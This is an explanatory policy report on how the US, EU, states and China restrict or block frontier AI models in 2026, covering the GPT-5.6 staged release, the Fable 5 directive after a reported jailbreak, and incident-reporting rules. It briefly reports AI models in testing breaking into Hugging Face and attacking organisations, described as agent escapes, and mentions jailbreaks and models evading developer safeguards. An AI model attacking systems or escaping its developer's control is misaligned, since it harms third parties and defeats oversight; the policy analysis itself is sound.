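OpenAI had been discussing the release of GPT-5.6 with officials since before Anthropic switched off Fable 5, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. In Techopedia's blunter account, Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval. The same day, Altman told staff that OpenAI would first release the model to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, as The Information first reported.

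The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office. According to Axios, it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

Officials were worried about the model's capability, which Axios' source called "Mythos-like". The source said the administration wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards for models this powerful. Test results in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, the largest version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below the "critical"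 cyber threshold in its own safety policy.

The limited preview began on Friday 26 June, the day Lutnick let approved American institutions resume using Mythos 5. Twenty partners got access, some through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), for *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent names and officials gave feedback. If officials could reject a name, they were choosing OpenAI's customers. It isn't publicly known whether they rejected any.

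CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the release. OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed the idea of a green light, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is legally correct, since the executive order of 2 June authorises no compulsory approval, but it describes what happened poorly. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the preview at the government's request and that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default". Altman was also dealing with the official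 who had just forced a competitor's two best models off the market.

OpenAI had its own reason to agree. It described the preview as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, and that release came within two weeks.

### How the two cases compare

| | Directive to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Licence requirement under export law, with a threat of penalties | Request with no stated legal force |
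| Timing | Three days after the public launch | Before the launch |
| Trigger | A reported jailbreak of a highly capable model | The model's capability |
| Warning | 90 minutes, according to a source at Anthropic | Discussions over at least two weeks |
| Who lost or lacked access | Foreign nationals by law, everyone in practice | Everyone except about 20 partners |
| Length | 18 days, or 14 for institutions approved to use Mythos 5 | 13 days |
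| How it ended | A letter from Lutnick that let him reimpose the controls | An announcement by OpenAI after CAISI's tests |

The restrictions were similar in length, but the one on Anthropic did more damage because people were already relying on Fable 5. Nobody outside OpenAI's group of testers had built a product on GPT-5.6. A delay before launch also lets a developer plan, whereas Anthropic had to shut down a working service in one evening.

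The request was broader than the directive in one respect. Lutnick's letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans if it could identify them, while OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from almost all Americans too. Quartz (2026) notes that this went beyond the voluntary review in the June executive order, because the government had helped choose which users got access.

A government request is also harder to challenge in court than an order. Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech could at least sue over the export order, but a business waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had trouble identifying a government decision to challenge. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Other critics pointed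 out to Roytburg and Nolan that officials who publish no criteria and allow no appeal can favour one company over another.

### Later models

OpenAI also limited part of a later release. On 1 September it said its Astra model had reached the "critical" cyber threshold that GPT-5.6 had stayed below. It planned to release Astra broadly but to give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It is unclear whether the government had any part in that decision.

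There is no documented public case of officials delaying or changing a named model from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, or any of the models Anthropic released in November. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the government doesn't say which models it reviews. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but would not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

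Officials may also have restricted models in secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If officials have rejected models, the White House's July statement that companies make these decisions alone was wrong or is out of date. But VandeHei names no model or developer. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the three versions of GPT-5.6 would already count as "several", so the remark may refer partly or entirely to publicly known cases.

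### The request to pause cryptography research

The clearest example of officials treating several developers alike involves cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages secret. On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay within a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

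OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed the discoveries behind the reported request. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

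Neither company mentioned a request to pause, and as of 4 December the companies and the NSA had not confirmed or denied one. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That sounds like an objection to a pause, but it doesn't confirm that anyone asked for one. The White House circulated the statement, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, praised the companies' cooperation.

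The reports about compliance come from unnamed sources. VandeHei writes that Google had also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent, and that it's unclear whether all the companies paused. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, relays reports that Anthropic stopped in October and Google and OpenAI in November. He also says the order came the week before his article, which can't be right if the companies stopped because of it. The New York Times' account, in which the NSA made its request weeks earlier, fits the other dates better.

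According to a Reuters report relayed by Wheatley, the NSA is considering going further by requiring researchers at AI companies to get security clearances before continuing this work. It also reportedly wants to see any new code-breaking discovery first. Nobody has explained how it could enforce a clearance requirement on theoretical mathematics.

The cryptography case resembles the GPT-5.6 request more than the June directive. Officials learned of a dangerous ability from the developers before the public could use it, and they privately asked for restraint. The list included both Anthropic and its main competitor.

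### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had been in open conflict with another part of the administration for months before the June directive. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025 under a special usage policy, and later insisted on being able to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

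Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 27 February to accept. It refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. These dates come from the appeal court's opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force the company to cooperate, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

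Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. It won one case and lost the other:

- The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down the designation under this law, finding that it was also unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. A permanent injunction still blocks it.
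- The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California decision instead of rejecting it, because the second statute is broader. The judges did not require malicious intent. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

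The courts disagree more directly about motive, though they had the same facts. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but found "no causal connection" between them and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Such petitions usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks this one has a better chance than most, given the dissent and the conflict with California.

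National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the Act against any American supplier whose restrictions on its technology conflict with what the government wants to do. The developer would lose its defence contracts, but the public wouldn't lose access to its models.

### Why did only Anthropic receive an order?

Just Security wrote after the June directive that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a link to the Pentagon dispute. The more innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already public and someone had reported a jailbreak, so officials who wanted it withdrawn had to persuade or compel Anthropic. GPT-5.6 was still unreleased, so they could ask OpenAI to wait.

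The GPT-5.6 request is the best evidence for this explanation. In June, an administration official said that no other company's model was as capable as Mythos. When OpenAI produced one that officials considered comparable, they intervened within two weeks, although OpenAI had no similar quarrel with the Pentagon. Lutnick handled both cases. OpenAI agreed to the request, whereas the administration says Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

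The factual difference does less to explain why officials restricted Mythos 5, which was neither public nor the model with the reported jailbreak. They could have let its American users have access, as they did two weeks later. The difference also doesn't explain why Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes when OpenAI got weeks of discussion, unless officials believed attackers were about to use the jailbreak.

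Bad relations might explain the haste. David Sacks, who publicly defended the order, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. The conflict also seems to have spread beyond the Pentagon. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign in April, only days into leading CAISI, and some officials thought the dispute was the reason. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so this episode is more closely connected to the June decision than anything Hegseth did.

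Other developers also had better access to the president. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk each spoke to Trump shortly before he called off the signing of the executive order's first draft in May, according to press reports summarized in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). That shows influence over policy in general, but it is little evidence of how officials would have handled a jailbreak at Meta.

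Two facts count against the political explanation. Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, while the Pentagon kept fighting Anthropic in court. The administration had also approved 111 more organisations for Mythos before the launch, which would be odd if officials were looking for an excuse to punish the company. No court has examined the Commerce Department's motives, and the two courts that examined the Pentagon's reached opposite conclusions.

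The facts of the two launches probably explain why officials acted against Fable 5, and distrust may help explain why they acted so abruptly. A fairer test would be a similar jailbreak of another company's public model. FAR.AI's July tests came close to this. Its jailbreaks worked on two of the four leading models it attacked, and no public order followed. But those two models may have been much less capable than Mythos, in which case officials would have had less reason to intervene.

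### What an evenly applied rule would cover

Lutnick's order rested on three facts that are also true of many other products: the model had strong hacking abilities, someone had got past its safeguards, and its developer couldn't reliably identify foreign users.

**Models of similar ability.** GPT-5.6 met the first and third conditions when it became public in July, and Astra has since passed a threshold that GPT-5.6 did not. As Techzine pointed out the day after the order, rival models' safeguards can fail too, so a consistent government would need to restrict each new frontier model as soon as someone reported a jailbreak. If officials judged models only by what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, the rule would cover even more of them, because Anthropic found in its retest that several older, cheaper models could do the same work.

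Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell access to Fable 5 through their cloud platforms. An is-informed letter goes to a single company, so a government that wanted to restrict all access would have to write to the resellers too. They would then face Anthropic's problem on a larger scale, because their business customers often build services for users with whom the cloud company has no direct contact. If it had received such a letter, Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, would have had to check the nationality of people using Bedrock or stop selling the model.

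OpenAI has offered GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders through a programme called Daybreak. These tools are meant for security work that Fable 5's safeguards often block. If the danger is that foreign military intelligence will obtain hacking abilities, the case for licensing them is therefore stronger than the case for licensing a general chatbot. The same argument could extend to ordinary software for scanning networks and testing exploits, much of which is free to download.

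Google and OpenAI also employ researchers from many countries, and a letter like Anthropic's would have barred their foreign employees too. The clearance rule the NSA is considering for cryptography would have a similar effect. Experts told Reuters that foreign researchers would probably have to stop working, even on material they had written themselves.

A rule this broad would be very costly, which may be why officials have preferred to deal with companies one at a time. They could narrow the rule by setting a capability threshold and requiring evidence that a jailbreak gives access to abilities above that threshold.

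### Open-weight and Chinese models

Neither the order nor the requests could have had much effect on a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't shut off copies that other people run, the export rules largely exclude published software, and the August framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Whether or not a model's weights are public, Lutnick can't make a Chinese developer withdraw it in China, though he could stop American companies from supplying the developer with chips or hosting its models.

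Wheatley cites experts who think the best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only about 90 days, a shorter lag than AISI measured for open-weight models in cybersecurity. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which came close to the top American models on independent tests and beat them on some, according to CNBC, as cited in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. A month after defending the order against Anthropic, Sacks called this worrying and warned that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead.

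The lag limits what an American restriction can achieve. If a foreign model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards will be available in 90 days, even a permanent ban on the American model delays attackers by only about 90 days. After that, the ban mainly affects people who obey it. They also lose the protection of the American developer's monitoring, because nobody watches for misuse when attackers run the foreign model on their own computers.

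A three-month delay can still be valuable if defenders have the model in the meantime. A staged release allows this, but the June order at first did not. Keeping a model from the public may also lengthen the lag a little if Chinese developers have been training their own models on its answers.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) argues the opposite, that every pause gives China more time to steal American technology and overtake its makers. The argument is more convincing for a pause in research than for a delayed release, since a developer can keep improving a model before selling it. Anthropic's researchers were reportedly very frustrated by the cryptography pause for this reason. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

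Restricting American models can still be useful when weaker foreign models are available, because the foreign models may match only their simpler abilities. Before restricting a model, officials would have to check whether models people can already download have the particular ability they fear, and repeat the check every few months.

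## What do European, state and Chinese laws require, and which can stop a model?

The European Union and China can stop a developer from offering a model in their territory. California and New York can't, because their laws on frontier models rely on published safety plans, incident reports and fines. The European, Californian and New York laws don't normally require a developer to report a jailbreak that hasn't harmed anyone, such as the one in the Amazon report.

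### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Article 55 mainly requires these developers to test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware from theft and intrusion. These obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 doesn't specify how often safeguards may fail.

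Under the Act, a serious incident involves actual harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, not for the models underneath. Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't help much.

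Developers therefore rely mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

### Jailbreaks and incidents in the Code of Practice

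Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. They must test how far people have bypassed their safeguards, and allow for further failures when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, they must improve the safeguards and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

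There is no fixed threshold for acceptable risk. Each developer defines its own risk levels and explains to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. But the Code's description of cyber risk is fairly close to Anthropic's uplift test. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and the cyber category includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A jailbreak that produces only what cheaper models already offer would add little risk of this kind.

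If a signatory knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to a serious incident, it must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. This report covers the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the cause, including any failure of the safeguards.

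The Code also covers a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own. But if it seriously undermines the case for keeping the model available, the developer must revise its Model Report, the risk assessment given to the AI Office at launch. The developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the revision and then five business days to share it. The AI Office could therefore learn of a dangerous jailbreak before anyone is hurt, though perhaps not quickly.

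Independent evaluators can publish more freely than participants in Anthropic's biology bounty. A signatory can delay an evaluator's publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. It also promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

### How the European Commission can stop a model

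Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's powers escalate from demanding information to evaluating the model, and then to asking the developer to take specific measures. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model if it lacks the information to judge compliance, or in order to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation.

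*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, the condition for requesting better safeguards against a systemic risk, a milder measure, is stricter. An evaluation must first have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The text doesn't repeat this condition for withdrawal, but a court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate.

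A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

In July 2026, the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. These rules took effect on 10 August.

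An interim order is the EU measure most like the June directive, and it may have a similar legal weakness. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and Article 93 provides only for requests, so a developer could argue that the Commission can't use procedural rules to create a power to ban a model. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, though the Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying breach.

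Developers have much stronger protection against a fine than against an interim order. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, except business secrets. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file, except internal and certain other confidential documents. These rights begin only once the Commission has issued its findings, which is too late to help a developer facing an emergency interim order.

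Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* points to a more general protection, Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which also applies to developers of general-purpose models. Article 18 requires an authority to give exact grounds for a measure and explain how to appeal. The authority must normally hear the company first and allow at least ten working days for a response. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Lutnick's June letter, by contrast, did not give Anthropic a specific explanation or a review date.

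The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. These experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object in writing if it thinks an expert isn't independent or qualified.

A developer can also settle by offering, during talks with the AI Office, to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make the offer binding and declare that no further action is needed. It can reopen the case on grounds that include a broken commitment, misleading information and a significant change in the model's systemic risks. Anthropic's June settlement was similar, but Lutnick kept somewhat broader grounds for reopening it.

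Developers can challenge any Commission decision under the Act in the EU's Court of Justice, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. Suing doesn't automatically suspend the decision, so a developer that wants to keep its model available during the case has to ask the court for temporary relief.

A withdrawal under Article 93 would apply to the EU market, not to people of particular nationalities. Anthropic could comply by blocking users in EU countries, as it already does in China, and leave the model running elsewhere.

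### Has the Commission used these powers?

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after Lutnick's order, so it could not have used them in the June dispute. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus didn't delay the powers over general-purpose models, and the consolidated text shows no change to Article 93. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the package made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems that developers build on their own models.

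Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Fable 5 is too new for this grace period.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the European Commission had requested a withdrawal or issued an interim order. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes talks with developers as its first choice and says it may use its formal powers when talks aren't enough.

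The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The most serious cases so far concern attacks by the models themselves. During tests this summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission sent them formal questions in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to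 open proceedings in December or January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The companies may challenge that interpretation in court. The dispute doesn't affect jailbreaks of public models, which the Act clearly covers.

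The Commission has responded to these attacks much more slowly than American officials did in June. Caution isn't the only reason, since at least one of OpenAI's models was unreleased and there was no public service to withdraw.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

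These large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the framework includes the ability levels at which they think a model could cause a catastrophe, and what they will do about the risk. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They may not lie about these risks or about following their framework.

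Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but the law doesn't require any particular level of protection against jailbreaks. If Anthropic promised in its framework to block every reported jailbreak within a week, California could enforce that promise, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes four kinds of "critical safety incident": model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that causes injury, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The last category covers a model deceiving its developer, not a person using a jailbreak to get past the safeguards.

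The second category covers disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the law also refers to a model acting without meaningful human oversight, so it might not cover a criminal who directed a jailbroken model through each step of an attack.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to Counsel Stack, the report to the state includes the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

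SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release or withdraw a model. The attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a developer can defend itself before it has to pay. But the state can share incident reports with the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so a report filed in California could reach the Commerce Department, which could respond with another export order.

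### New York's RAISE Act and federal efforts to override state law

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the final law. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to report a critical failure of technical controls if the failure clearly showed that such harm had become more likely. Under that wording, a developer might have had to report a universal jailbreak before anyone used it to cause harm.

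Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and replaced the definition of an incident with one much like California's. The main difference is that developers in New York will have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the state can't order a developer to withdraw a model.

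The Trump administration wants a single national policy in place of state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify any it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers must comply with SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. The same will be true of the RAISE Act from January.

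Overriding these laws would remove the duty to report incidents and publish safety plans. The federal review process is voluntary, so Congress would have to create a new duty to replace the old one. States would lose no power to stop a model, since neither law gives them that power.

### China's approval system

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching an AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots. The rules don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

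Assessors check safeguards before launch. To meet the technical requirements, a service has to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should not answer. Most of these concern forbidden content, such as political material, so a high score is weak evidence about whether a jailbroken model could help a hacker.

After launch in China, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also restrict or cut off anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. Regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. A company can challenge a penalty under general administrative law, but it has a strong reason not to, because it will need approval for its next product.

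### Reporting deadlines compared

| Law or code | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
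| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| China's rules for public AI services | Illegal content or illegal use that the provider discovers | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours |

New York's deadline is shorter than most of the European ones, but the Code covers many more events. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to break into a hospital chain and caused $200 million in damage without hurting anyone, a signatory of the Code would have to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. In California and New York, the developer would probably not have to report it.

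### A harmless narrow jailbreak under each law

Suppose a researcher finds a narrow jailbreak that gets a public model to point out known software flaws. Other models can find the same flaws, and nobody uses the jailbreak to cause harm.

| Law or code | Must the developer report it? | Could it lead to withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, because there was no serious harm | Possible in theory, but the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary |
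| EU Code of Practice | Not as an incident, though it may belong in an updated Model Report | Only if the developer decided that the model's risks were no longer acceptable |
| California SB 53 | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | No |
| China's rules for public AI services | Only if it produced illegal content or someone used it illegally | Yes, if regulators found a serious violation or the provider refused to correct one |

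In Europe, the answer depends on what the jailbreak reveals about the model's other safeguards. If the AI Office found that the same technique also got the model to build difficult new exploits, it could have good grounds to request better safeguards, even with no victims. If the developer refused and an attack seemed likely, an interim order would be much easier to defend. In California and New York, the developer would still not have to report anything until someone was seriously harmed.

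Under Chinese law, whether a developer must report a jailbreak depends more on what the model produced than on how severe the jailbreak was. A list of known flaws probably wouldn't create this duty, but even simple attack code could, because the law prohibits supplying tools for breaking into networks.

Unlike the European and state laws, Anthropic's June commitments to the US government cover significant jailbreaks that have caused no harm. It is unclear whether this example would qualify.

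## What should a law that lets government block a model contain?

A good law would let the government order a dangerous model blocked within hours, but only if a named official first wrote down what the danger was and what the developer had to do to get the order lifted. The order would lapse within days unless a judge extended it. The rules Howard Lutnick relied on in June required none of this. By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills that would let officials block models, some with similar limits, but none had passed Congress.

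### What Anthropic has proposed

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published days before the Commerce Department's order, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block models. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and used the Federal Aviation Administration as his main example of a regulator. Under his proposal, outside experts would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block a release or reverse it. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

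Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published the same month, specifies four grounds on which an agency could act: the developer had not published the required reports, its evaluator was not independent or qualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on new releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. When the June order came, Anthropic protested that such decisions need a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts.

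Anthropic later offered Congress a draft bill that would strictly limit the government's power to block models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, citing Politico, reports that officials could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt one on its own. Anthropic says the bill represents its June framework, but the framework listed going to court as one of several options, while the bill requires it.

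Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its five proposals: risk assessments before companies train models or use them internally, independent testing backed by a government power to block, evaluators inside companies, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model helps build its successor, and safety thresholds for further progress. Under the threshold proposal, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could block training or deployment when a model's abilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not improved to match. This is close to the capability test that the administration had used to defend its June order.

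The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts it is strong enough, because a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little.

### Bills in Congress and other proposals

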